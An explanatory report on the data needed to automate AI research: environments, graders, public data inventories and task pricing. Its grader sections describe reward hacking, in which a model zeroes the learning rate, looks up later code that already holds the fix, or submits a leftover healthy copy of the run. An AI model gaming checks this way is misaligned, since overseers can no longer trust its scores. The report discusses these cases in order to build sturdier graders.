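# Training data for AI research and development: supply, cost and effect on the pace of automation

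## What training data for AI research is

Training data for AI research is the material from which an AI model learns to build better AI models. It includes text about that work, recordings of people doing it, and practice problems drawn from it. AI research here means the whole job, including choosing ideas, writing code, running training and interpreting the results. AI companies want to automate this job because a model that could do it would help them develop its successors faster. This report examines whether a lack of suitable data will delay such systems, and by how much.

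The evidence so far is mixed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls a data bottleneck at this stage "plausible", though it is sceptical that data will matter decisively later on. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, however, so outsiders cannot check what METR concluded about data. The speed-up also does not rule out a data shortage, because progress can double and still be slower than it would have been with better data.

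### Three ways a model learns

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Training adjusts these weights. Companies train models in three main ways, and each needs a different kind of data.

One small job, diagnosing a fault in a training run, serves as the example throughout. An engineer is training a new model and watching its loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts. Over a week the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.1, then within minutes it jumps to 4.5 (all three numbers are assumptions). The cause may be a block of corrupted text in the data, a learning rate that is too high, or one chip among thousands returning wrong numbers. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Each fault needs a different repair, and the chips cost money every hour the engineer spends looking for the cause.

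In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and code, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label or score the data.

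For the loss jump, the right text would be a blog post in which an engineer describes a similar failure, traces it to a bad batch of data, and explains how the team went back to a saved copy of the model and skipped that batch. One such post has very little effect on a model, but training on many teaches it the usual causes and remedies. Forethought points out that current models learned a concept like the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and codebases that use it in varied contexts, not from the original paper. There is no comparable literature on failures in the largest training runs, because most of the engineers who see them work for companies that keep the details private.

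A blog post also leaves out most of the work. The writer names the cause but skips the wrong guesses, the plots that showed nothing, and the odd reading that changed the search. A demonstration can supply some of this. In the second way of learning, usually called supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a trajectory, a step-by-step record of someone doing a task well. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the model now learns to predict what the engineer did next, such as which log they opened, which command they typed, or when they stopped the run.

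*Env-RL*, Ashfaque's personal project about teaching models to supervise training, illustrates what such a record contains. In this account, senior engineers follow an unwritten checklist. Every one to three passes through the data, they look at the signals, diagnose a problem, choose a remedy, apply it and resume. A run of 40 passes involves more than 20 judgement calls, and the value lies in applying the right rule at the right moment. A screen recording shows when the engineer acted, but it captures the reason only if the engineer talks or writes while working.

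Imitation is limited because the model learns what this engineer did, detours included, and gets no signal about whether a different route would have worked better. Reinforcement learning, the third way, doesn't need a recording of someone finding the fault. The model receives the broken run, with its code, its logs and the tools to restart it. It tries to fix the run many times, something scores each try, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Von Csefalvay's *The post-training instrument cluster* says that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate, while reinforcement learning teaches it to optimise. Someone still has to build the broken run and a reliable way of telling when it is fixed.

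Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil argue in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025) that this third kind of data now matters most. Labelling by low-paid contractors was enough to teach early models the basics, they write, but teaching models to manage large projects or debug intricate systems requires interactive software built by full-time specialists, whose unwritten knowledge is now the bottleneck. They also expect interactive environments to stay useful as models improve, just as a game can occupy players of very different skill. All three write for Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their point about unwritten knowledge fits the loss-jump case well, but the expectation that environments will stay useful needs qualifying, because individual tasks do stop being useful.

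### Environments, tasks, graders and attempts

The trade in this kind of data has its own terms, and using them loosely leads to wrong estimates. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment start-ups for a post published in early 2026, define an environment as the set of actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. In the loss-jump example, the environment is a computer holding the training code, the logs, some saved copies of the model and a few chips to run it on. A task is an instruction to reach some goal in that environment, plus a grader. The instruction might be to find out why the loss jumped at step 41,200 and restore the run. The grader is whatever produces the score, which here might be a program that restarts the repaired run for 500 steps and checks the loss. An attempt is one try by the model from start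 to finish.

Some people in the industry use "environment" to mean a single software container with one task in it, while others use it to mean a collection with many tasks. A simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. A company reported to have bought 1,000 environments could therefore have bought 1,000 tasks or 100,000, so the number of tasks is a better measure.

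Much of the difficulty is in the grader. If it checks only that the loss does not jump again, a model could set the learning rate to zero. The weights would stop changing and the loss would stay flat, so the model would get full marks even though no training was taking place. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work the task was meant to require. A better grader would check that the loss keeps falling at about its old rate, but the model may find a way round that too. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One of their examples is a model that looks up later versions of the code it is supposed to repair, which already contain the fix.

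Difficulty matters as well, for a mathematical reason. Some common algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), learn by comparing attempts at the same task. In simplified form, each attempt's signal is its own score minus the group's average:

signal = score of the attempt − average score of the group

A model might attempt a task 64 times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's training signal is its score minus this average, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the model shifts towards what the successful attempts did. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average, so every signal is zero and the model learns nothing, however much computing power the attempts used.

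Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The two rules roughly agree, since at a pass rate of 2%, 64 independent attempts produce at least one success about 73% of the time, and 128 attempts about 92% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 64 attempts produce one only 6% of the time. A company might also drop a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. As models improve, a task built around a broken run may go from too hard in spring to useful in summer and too easy by winter, so a count of existing tasks means little unless it specifies the model they are for.

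A company can also use an environment's tasks purely as a test, or collect successful attempts as demonstrations and train another model to imitate them. This kind of fine-tuning can work from a single good trajectory, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader and attempts with different outcomes. Imitation is more practical where good examples are easy to get and a grader is hard to build, which may be true of a fair amount of AI research.

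### The six phases of AI research

Finding one fault is a small part of a machine learning engineer's job. *Evals in the age of Jarvis*, an essay on testing AI agents, describes most of the work as watching experiments, reading logs and deciding when to kill a run. It argues that a good test would measure whether a model can keep track of what it is doing throughout a month-long project, and that having it classify a single log line would reveal little. Anyone estimating how much training data the whole job requires first needs a list of its tasks.

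Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has made the most detailed public attempt. Its earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, found researchers describing their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, which is accurate but too coarse to plan data around. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) goes much further. O\*NET is a database that breaks down about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here, so Epoch wrote its own list, with over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI, which sorts its coding agents' work by the same scheme in *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the categories as phases:

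| Phase | Work in it | Illustration: the loss jump |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether the run is worth saving |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | A test that separates bad data from a faulty chip |
| Build | Code and datasets | A filter for the corrupted text |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Noticing the jump, restarting from a saved copy |
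| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Checking whether the fault damaged the model |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Telling other teams what broke |

The phases are still broad. Epoch AI splits "run" into monitoring training and evaluation runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to users, and then lists separate tasks under each. It divided a task further wherever the parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. This rule makes sense for data too, since jobs that sound alike can differ greatly in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from November, reports that the company's agents succeed unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. A single average for "running experiments" would have hidden this gap, though the figures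 do not show that data explains it.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own reporting, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and the list as a first attempt, drawn from earlier literature and brainstorming. If the list omits tasks, an estimate of training data costs based on it will be too low. The estimate could also be too high, because AI systems may not need to do some human tasks. Systems that share information directly, for example, might never need to write a summary memo.

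### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean at least three things. Forethought uses a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means a company needs more of what it already has. A hypothetical company might own 300 training runs, each with one planted fault, and find that its model still improves with each new batch. Another 3,000 of the same difficulty would help, and the company knows roughly what they would cost because it has built such runs before.

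Data falls short on quality when it teaches the right skill at too low a level. For example, many recordings might show engineers who respond to every jump in the training loss by going back to a saved copy and lowering the learning rate. This often works, but nobody learns what caused the jump. Better recordings would show an engineer replaying the same batch on different chips until only one explanation is left. Harder tasks also raise quality, such as diagnosing a run with two faults that mask each other. Removing the worst of the existing data raises quality too, and is cheaper.

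A gap in coverage is a skill that the data does not show at all. In every example so far, somebody had already decided that the run was worth rescuing. A company could own records of 100,000 broken runs and have none that shows a researcher concluding that the whole experiment was a poor idea. This kind of judgement is usually called research taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, defines it as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher's decisions. *TastyBench* found plenty of benchmarks for engineering skill but few for anything else in AI research. Forethought sees the same imbalance in training data, where code is abundant and examples of taste are much scarcer. Published papers do not fill the gap, because they mostly report the experiments that researchers chose to run and leave out the ideas they rejected. Taste is also hard to grade,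 because experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better.

More data on one research task does not make up for missing data on another, though the two shortages are often treated as one. Ten times as many training runs with a single fault to fix will not teach a model which experiments to start. How much a gap in coverage matters depends on transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. If practice at fixing ordinary software also makes a model good at fixing training runs, a company can go without data on many research tasks and lose little. Forethought judges that what models learn from reinforcement learning still generalises only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to construct data for most parts of the research job, by recording researchers' screens or by building environments for one kind of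 task after another. The extent of transfer is probably the largest uncertainty in the total cost.

To estimate the delay, an analyst would first count the data that already exists, then work out the cost of new tasks, including the human work of building them and the computing power for training on them. The analyst would then subtract what companies can get more cheaply through transfer from commercial training, recorded work and tasks that AI systems build. The remainder gives a cost and a time, which the analyst would need to check against how AI agents actually perform at research before using them to forecast the pace of automation.

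## Counting the data that already exists

An inventory of training data for AI research should start with a list of the tasks that AI researchers do. For each task, an analyst looks for text that explains it, records of people doing it, and practice tasks that a computer can score.

An analyst can record what data exists for each task in turn. For restarting a training run after the loss jumps, papers and posts explain the method, but records of engineers doing it are rare. Meta published the logbook of its OPT-175B training run in 2022, which shows engineers lowering the learning rate and going back to an earlier saved copy of the model when the loss diverged. Few companies have released anything similar since. Public practice tasks with a planted fault and a grader are even rarer. Repeating this for the more than sixty tasks on Epoch AI's list takes a while. Counting the total number of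 tokens is much quicker, and it does show how small the specialised part of the web is.

### Public text, papers and code

The usual figure for all public text comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), which they revised in 2024. They took the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and multiplied it by the plain text on an average page:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

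Their own median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, presumably because they used ranges instead of single numbers. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged from other groups' filtering experiments that companies can train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. Companies can also train on the same text several times, which can help as much as having up to three to five times more text. If 20% is usable and repetition has the effect of tripling it (assumptions within those ranges), 510 trillion tokens become 306 trillion. This is close to the widely quoted figure of 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives that figure a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion therefore counts good text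 more than once, and the distinct usable text is nearer 100 trillion tokens. The estimate dates from June 2024, but people still rely on it, including willdepue in *A Stargate for Data*, an essay on what a very large data collection project would involve.

Machine learning papers are a tiny part of the total. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026) draws on roughly 500,000 of them from arXiv, the site where most researchers in the field post their work. They cover eight AI and machine learning categories from January 2016 to July 2026. In *Re2* (2025), a dataset of papers and their peer reviews, most papers are 6,000 to 16,000 tokens long. This gives a low and a high estimate:

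500,000 papers × 6,000 tokens = 3 billion tokens

500,000 papers × 16,000 tokens = 8 billion tokens

A rough check supports the lower end. *Olmix* (2026) describes an open training mix that contains 20.8 billion tokens from arXiv, across all fields. By its own count, arXiv had 2.98 million papers in March 2026 (*Monthly Submissions*, 2026), so machine learning makes up about a sixth of them. A sixth of 20.8 billion is 3.5 billion tokens, and the true figure should be higher because the arXiv text in that mix dates from 2023. Even 8 billion tokens would be about one in 64,000 of the tokens on the indexed web.

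Code is harder to count. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe a public collection of over 900 billion tokens, covering software of every kind. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) still calls it the industry standard. Developers who filter more strictly keep much less. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, lists a pool with 137 billion tokens of GitHub code alongside 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages. The model's developers repeated the code about three times in the final mix.

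None of these figures separates machine learning code from the rest. GitHub counted 4.3 million AI projects in 2025, according to @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは*, a Japanese article on the company's annual survey. That number covers far more than research. Notebooks, which are documents that mix code, results and comments, are a better proxy because data scientists use them heavily. *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant* (2022) found 7.24 million distinct notebooks on GitHub in April 2021, containing 27.2 billion tokens. Many are coursework or tutorials, so these figures probably overstate the amount of research code at that date.

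Another way to estimate the amount of code is to start from the number of papers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reports that Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their repositories, listed more than 142,000 distinct arXiv papers in January 2024. If we assume 50,000 tokens of code per paper, their repositories would contain about 7 billion tokens. Adding the text of the papers to either code estimate gives somewhere between 10 billion and 35 billion tokens of machine learning text.

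The supply of public code is growing fast, but a shrinking share of it comes from people. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that monthly commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 7.4 billion in September. AI agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes) by September, up from 17% in March. Code written by agents mostly demonstrates skills that models already have.

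More tokens do not necessarily cover more skills, though people often treat the token count as a count of skills. Another 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each (both figures are assumptions) would add a billion tokens, increasing the stock of papers by 12% to 33%, but might not close any gaps in coverage.

### What papers and repositories leave out

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) call the loss of failed and rejected ideas from published papers the "storytelling tax" in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. To show how much failure goes unreported, they analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the money spent and 59.2% of the tokens used. Human researchers may waste less than agents do, but their papers don't contain enough information to calculate how much they waste.

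Papers also omit details that anyone repeating the work would need. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, a model tries to reproduce published machine learning papers, and experts have broken each reproduction into a long list of requirements. Liu and colleagues checked 8,921 of these requirements, from 23 papers, against the text of the papers. The text fully specified only 45.4% of them, and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing settings, such as the learning rate, made up 26.2% of the gaps.

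The authors' code could fill many of these gaps, but it is often unavailable. *Paper2Code* (2025) looked for GitHub links in the abstracts of papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2024 and found them in 19.5%. The share of papers with public code is probably higher, since authors often put the link elsewhere in the paper. *Position* (2026), which examined the papers themselves, found a significant number with no links at all. Some of the code links were dead, and many repositories had the training code but not the trained model.

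Even where code exists, a training set may keep only its final state. Lozhkov and colleagues built The Stack v2 from the latest version of each project's main branch, which leaves out earlier versions and abandoned branches. But the history is often still public. *OctoPack* (2023) gathered close to 4 terabytes of code changes from 1.9 million repositories, so for software in general there is a large record of the steps by which code was developed.

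The known record for machine learning is much smaller. *Suggesting Code Edits in Interactive Machine Learning Notebooks Using Large Language Models* (2025) collected edits to 48,398 files from 792 projects. It reports an average of 2,079 tokens per file after an edit, which gives a total of about 100 million tokens. Even a full history of changes seldom includes the programmer's reasons for making them, and it omits experiments that someone ran but never saved.

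Much of this goes unrecorded because documenting it well enough for others to reuse takes enormous effort and brings little reward. *Symposium* (2026), a proposal for AI agents to publish everything they do to a shared history, calls optimisation experiments, negative results and dead ends the "lore of the laboratory", which colleagues pass on through notebooks and conversation.

Fuller records seem to help AI agents. Liu and colleagues converted papers and their code into a format that includes the missing settings and whatever failures they could recover. Agents using it answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4%, and their success at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. On five open-ended tasks, records of earlier failures sped up progress but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying anything new. The agents read these records while working and did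 not train on them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of the records' value as training data.

### Text about a task and a record of it

A large amount of text about a task may teach a model very little about doing it. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks the web contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps. In one of Reed's examples, the AI model Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing, from chess commentary instead of games.

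Code is the exception, because the text is the work itself. A model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has done a small piece of programming, but predicting the next line of a president's biography does not involve governing. Reed adds in a footnote that even code is an incomplete record of a software engineer's work, which is why excellent coding agents cannot yet take over the job.

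Reed uses the distinction to argue that automating AI research will not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields. The distinction applies equally well within AI research, where an analyst can ask whether the work in each phase happens in text and whether that text is public.

Building meets both criteria and so, perhaps surprisingly, does communicating. A paper is a complete example of a write-up, even though it is a poor record of an experiment. Peer reviews are real examples of researchers giving feedback, and most of those in *Re2* are between 300 and 1,100 tokens long.

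Running experiments produces commands, configuration files and logs. These are all text, so a model could learn from them much as it learns from code, but for the largest runs nearly all of them are private. Some design work is publicly recorded in the discussions around software projects, where programmers propose changes, reviewers object, and the code is revised in response. The Stack v2 also includes these discussions. Notebooks preserve calculations and charts from the analysis, but usually not the hunch that made someone distrust a result.

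Choosing what to work on is the part of AI research whose records least resemble code. The decision may be a single sentence spoken in a meeting, and the reasons may never be written down. Even when the decision is written down, no record shows what would have happened if the team had chosen a different project.

### Records of months-long projects

The gap is wider for longer work. One argument made in 2025, in response to forecasts of fast automation, is that there are almost no records of months-long projects. Six months into a project, a researcher draws on old code, earlier results, error reports, colleagues' comments and the literature, which together could exceed a million tokens. A model doing the same job has to learn which of these matter at each moment.

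According to this argument, a model can learn this only from complete workflows, meaning the whole sequence of inputs, attempts and feedback that led to a result. A model trained only on finished papers might learn that a literature review comes before an experiment. If it also had the earlier work the researcher drew on, it could learn how one experiment suggests the next. Joining short documents into long ones helps little, because the later parts don't depend on the earlier ones the way stages of a real project do.

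The argument also has a technical strand, about attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer weighs the tokens in its input. The weights over N tokens add up to 1, so the average weight is 1/N, and a long input would seem to spread attention too thin. But an average does not limit the weight of any single token. If one token's score is higher than all the others' by s, and the others are equal, its weight is

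e^s ÷ (e^s + N − 1)

The token needs a lead of about 6.9 to receive half of all the attention when N is 1,000, and about 13.8 when N is 1,000,000, so making the input a thousand times longer only doubles the required lead. A model can therefore focus within a very long input, but it still has to learn what to focus on.

The argument is right that few of these records are public. Its claim that models need them is less convincing, because reinforcement learning works without recordings. Reinforcement learning does need tasks, though, and willdepue writes that hard tasks are quickly running out too.

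Laboratories have much of the missing material, including the logs of failed runs, the full history of their code, and internal discussion of which projects to fund, but nobody outside can say how much. @IT reports GitHub figures showing that 81.5% of contributions in the year to August 2025 went to private repositories, which is a rough indication of how much software work as a whole is hidden from outsiders. willdepue points out that some of the knowledge exists only in people's heads.

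Companies have a commercial reason to keep such records private. A list of failed experiments would save a competitor the cost of repeating them, and willdepue expects exclusive data to become a major advantage as companies all buy the same chips. The logs may also contain customers' information or details useful to an attacker, so a company would have to clean them before release. An outsider can therefore list the data that everyone has, but will underestimate what a leading laboratory could train on.

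### Public research tasks with graders

The last part of the inventory is the easiest to count. Six well-known public collections ask AI agents to do machine learning work and then score the result:

| Collection | Tasks | How it grades an attempt |
|---|---:|---|
| MLGym | 13 | A script measures the result and compares it with a baseline |
| MLE-bench | 75 | Accuracy or a similar measure, ranked against human competitors |
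| RE-Bench | 7 | A score relative to a starting solution and a strong reference solution |
| PaperBench | 20 | A language model checks the work against a detailed list of requirements |
| ResearchGym | 5 | A script compares the result with earlier methods and the original authors' method |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | A score on held-out data, compared with the best published result |

Together, these benchmarks contain 140 tasks. More than half come from MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the most accurate model, so they call for much the same skill. ResearchGym, from 2026, sets a harder problem. It gives the agent the data and earlier methods from a published paper, hides the paper's own solution, and asks for a better method. The tasks in AIRS-Bench, also from 2026, come from recent papers too. Many of the 140 tasks are expensive to use even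 if the task itself is free, because every attempt needs specialised chips.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a task. ResearchGym divides its five tasks into 39 smaller ones, and counting those instead would raise the total from 140 to 174. The main PaperBench set has 20 papers, slightly fewer than Liu and colleagues analysed, but over 8,000 requirements. An agent cannot attempt most of these requirements separately, so 140 is the right figure if a task means an instruction with its own grader.

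A newer collection, *TasteVal* (2026), adds eight open-ended tasks, bringing the total to 148. They test how well a model chooses experiments, a skill that few of the older tasks require. One task supplies raw web text in nine languages, with roughly a hundred times as much in some languages as in others, and clean text for testing the result.

Counting all 148 as fresh training material is a second common error, because current models have probably seen many of them. Competitors often post their solutions to Kaggle contests, and the PaperBench papers come from a 2024 conference. A model that remembers a solution will succeed nearly every time without doing any research, so it will learn little from the task. Outsiders can rarely measure the problem because, as Lozhkov and colleagues point out, they can't tell how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests unless its developers disclose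 that data.

Publication dates show roughly which tasks a model could not have seen in training. Assuming its training text ended in December 2025, these are the 33 of the 148 tasks that come from ResearchGym, AIRS-Bench and *TasteVal*, as published. Even that count may be too high, because ResearchGym and AIRS-Bench draw on papers that the model may have read. A company that trains on any of these tasks can no longer use them as a fair test of its model.

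### The inventory by phase

The table compares the text, records and graded tasks available for each kind of work. For the kinds of work with the least data, a company would have to create data or rely on transfer. The entries are rough judgements about public material only.

| Phase | Text about the work | Records of the work | Graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Some advice on choosing problems | Almost none | Almost none |
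| Design | Plentiful in papers | Some, in software discussions and code reviews | A few, mainly in ResearchGym, AIRS-Bench and *TasteVal* |
| Build | Plentiful | Very large for software, much smaller for machine learning | Most of the 148 |
| Run | Some guides and technical reports | A few logbooks from large runs | Many at small scale, almost none at the scale of the largest runs |
| Analyse | Plentiful in papers | Some notebooks, usually without the failed analyses | Part of many tasks, but rarely scored separately |
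| Communicate | Some writing guides | Large, in papers and peer reviews | Almost none |

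## Pricing the human work of building a task

Public data is scarcest for choosing projects and running very large experiments, so a company that wants to train a model on this work has to pay someone to make the data. The natural unit to price is a single task, including its environment and grader. Much of the price is people's time, so an estimate should start with the steps involved and the hours each takes.

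### The steps of building a task

Builders usually start from something that models still can't do. AI companies test their current model, find a gap and order tasks to fill it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the companies that sell training data, describes a team that drew its model's abilities as a tree, with more than twenty basic abilities and 80 to 90 fields of use. The team's researchers add data to individual branches, then check whether those abilities have improved. In AI research, one branch might be diagnosing faults in training runs, and a task on that branch could be to diagnose the loss jump at step 41,200. One person Barber and Denain interviewed thought a very heavy user of coding agents might know better than an AI researcher where models fail.

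Next, an engineer builds the environment. For the loss jump, the engineer trains a small model, plants the fault, and gathers the code, logs and saved copies. The environment also has to respond properly to actions the engineer did not plan for. If the real cause is corrupted text and the model attempting the task replaces a chip, the restarted run should fail again. Huxiu reports that many suppliers still deliver static material, in which a person has worked out one route in advance and any other route may get no proper response. The environment must also reset after every attempt and keep data from simultaneous attempts separate.

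The instruction is short, but it has to mention everything the grader will check without giving away the answer. "Restore the run" could mean getting the loss back to 2.1 by any means, or doing so without losing more than a day of training. A model that picks the wrong reading will fail for a reason unrelated to its skill.

A program can grade some tasks by measuring a result, but others need an expert to write a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. In Sequoia Capital's mid-2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody compares writing a rubric to a professor preparing to mark essays. Foody runs Mercor, which supplies experts and tasks to AI companies. Someone writing a rubric for a slide deck has to anticipate perhaps ten different good decks and dozens of possible mistakes. Huxiu reports that some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria, and a few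 need more than a hundred.

A second expert then tries the task without seeing the solution, which the industry calls a blind solve. This matters most when the model never succeeds, because the task may be very hard or impossible, for example because a file is missing. The cost depends on how long the task takes. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a METR task that involves speeding up code for a financial program and takes human programmers about eight hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, one solve costs $800. METR actually spent a similar amount per task. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's study puts the cost of having people do the tasks at over $150,000. That is about $880 for each of the study's 170 tasks, excluding the cost of the supporting systems.

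The builder also runs the model on the task and reads the attempts that scored well, looking for reward hacking. Foody describes running ten attempts, scoring them, and having software and human reviewers check that the scores match the quality of the work. In the loss-jump task, the model might submit a healthy copy of the run that the engineer had left on the disk instead of making the repair. The engineer would then delete the copy, test again and perhaps find another trick. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

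Finally, the builder adjusts the difficulty. Foody's ideal is a task that the model gets right once or twice in 16 attempts, a pass rate of 6% to 13%. If the pass rate is too high, the builder might remove a hint or plant a second fault. Each change can undo earlier work. A second fault, for example, needs new checks in the grader and another blind solve. An estimate that counts each step only once will be too low.

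### What companies pay

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Very complex software engineering tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Assuming the people who build tasks cost $100 an hour, $200 pays for at most two hours of work and $2,000 for at most twenty. Most of the tasks on sale therefore took hours or days of work.

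An environment that supports many tasks has its own price. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, give about $20,000 for a copy of a website and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program. A buyer can reuse the copy, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks it supports:

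cost per task = price of the environment ÷ number of tasks + price of each task

If a $300,000 environment is used for 300 tasks and each task costs another $1,000 (the task count and the $1,000 are both assumptions), the total cost is $2,000 per task. With only 30 tasks, it is $11,000 per task.

Exclusive rights raise the price further. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as ones that let the seller supply other companies too. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* still reported that American AI companies may pay up to four or five times more to keep competitors from buying the same tasks. This multiple applies only to prices for shared use. A quote for custom work may already include exclusivity, in which case applying the multiple would make the estimate several times too high.

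In mid-2026, Foody gave a wider range than Barber and Denain, from $50 to $10,000 per task, with $2,000 as an example for law. A task might take ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, which costs $1,500, and Mercor adds a margin to that. The middle of the market looks much the same in both ranges. The difference between them doesn't show that prices changed in the first half of the year, because Foody's range comes from one seller and Barber and Denain's comes from several people across the industry.

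Huxiu reported in November 2026 that in China a record of a user's actions could sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a work scenario with the full process for about 10,000 yuan. Assuming 7 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $140 to $430 for the record and $1,400 for the scenario. These are recordings rather than tasks with graders, but the prices of the two are of the same order of magnitude.

In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (May 2026), Nathan Lambert mentions having heard a much larger figure, that Anthropic or OpenAI spend more than $10 million on single environments. This is hearsay, and "environment" may here mean a large collection of tasks. At the usual price per task, $10 million would buy 5,000 to 50,000 tasks, a plausible size for such a collection.

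A task's age also affects its value. As ChinaTalk points out, sellers have a reason to offer a task to as many customers as they can before models become too capable to benefit from it. A cheap task may therefore be a bargain for a company with a weaker model but worthless to one with a stronger model.

### Why research tasks cost more

None of these prices is specifically for AI research. According to Huxiu, sellers set prices partly by what an expert normally earns for similar work and how long the task takes. Both are unusually high for research.

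Advertised pay gives a starting point. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed a median of $90 an hour for maths and science roles open to US residents. For software and IT roles in all countries, hiring platforms' medians ranged from $30 to $110 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. A researcher at a leading AI company may earn more than any of these rates, and has little reason to build tasks for a contractor as a side job.

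Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that a lack of human expertise severely limits this work. His example is training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Building those tasks takes red-teamers, people skilled at attacking AI systems, and he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." Foody also reports a shortage. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from 2026, AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Both men sell this kind of work, and talk of scarcity helps them justify their prices.

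But one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. Both views can be true if only the best experts are scarce. AITraining.jobs lists a median of $90 an hour for red-teaming and safety roles open to US residents, the same as for maths and science, so companies can evidently advertise for ordinary red-teamers without paying a large premium, whereas McIntyre was talking about the best ones. For AI research, a company can probably hire plenty of engineers who know how to fix a small training run, but very few people who have managed one of the largest.

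Most of those few already work for AI companies. Barber and Denain give confidentiality and the companies' own expertise as reasons to build AI research tasks in-house. Part of the cost is therefore researchers' working hours, which don't appear on an invoice. Lambert found that researchers in China spent meaningful time working on environments themselves because the data they could buy was relatively poor. An unnamed source told Huxiu that nine in ten researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek do work related to data. If this is even roughly right, an estimate based only on purchases would miss most of the cost.

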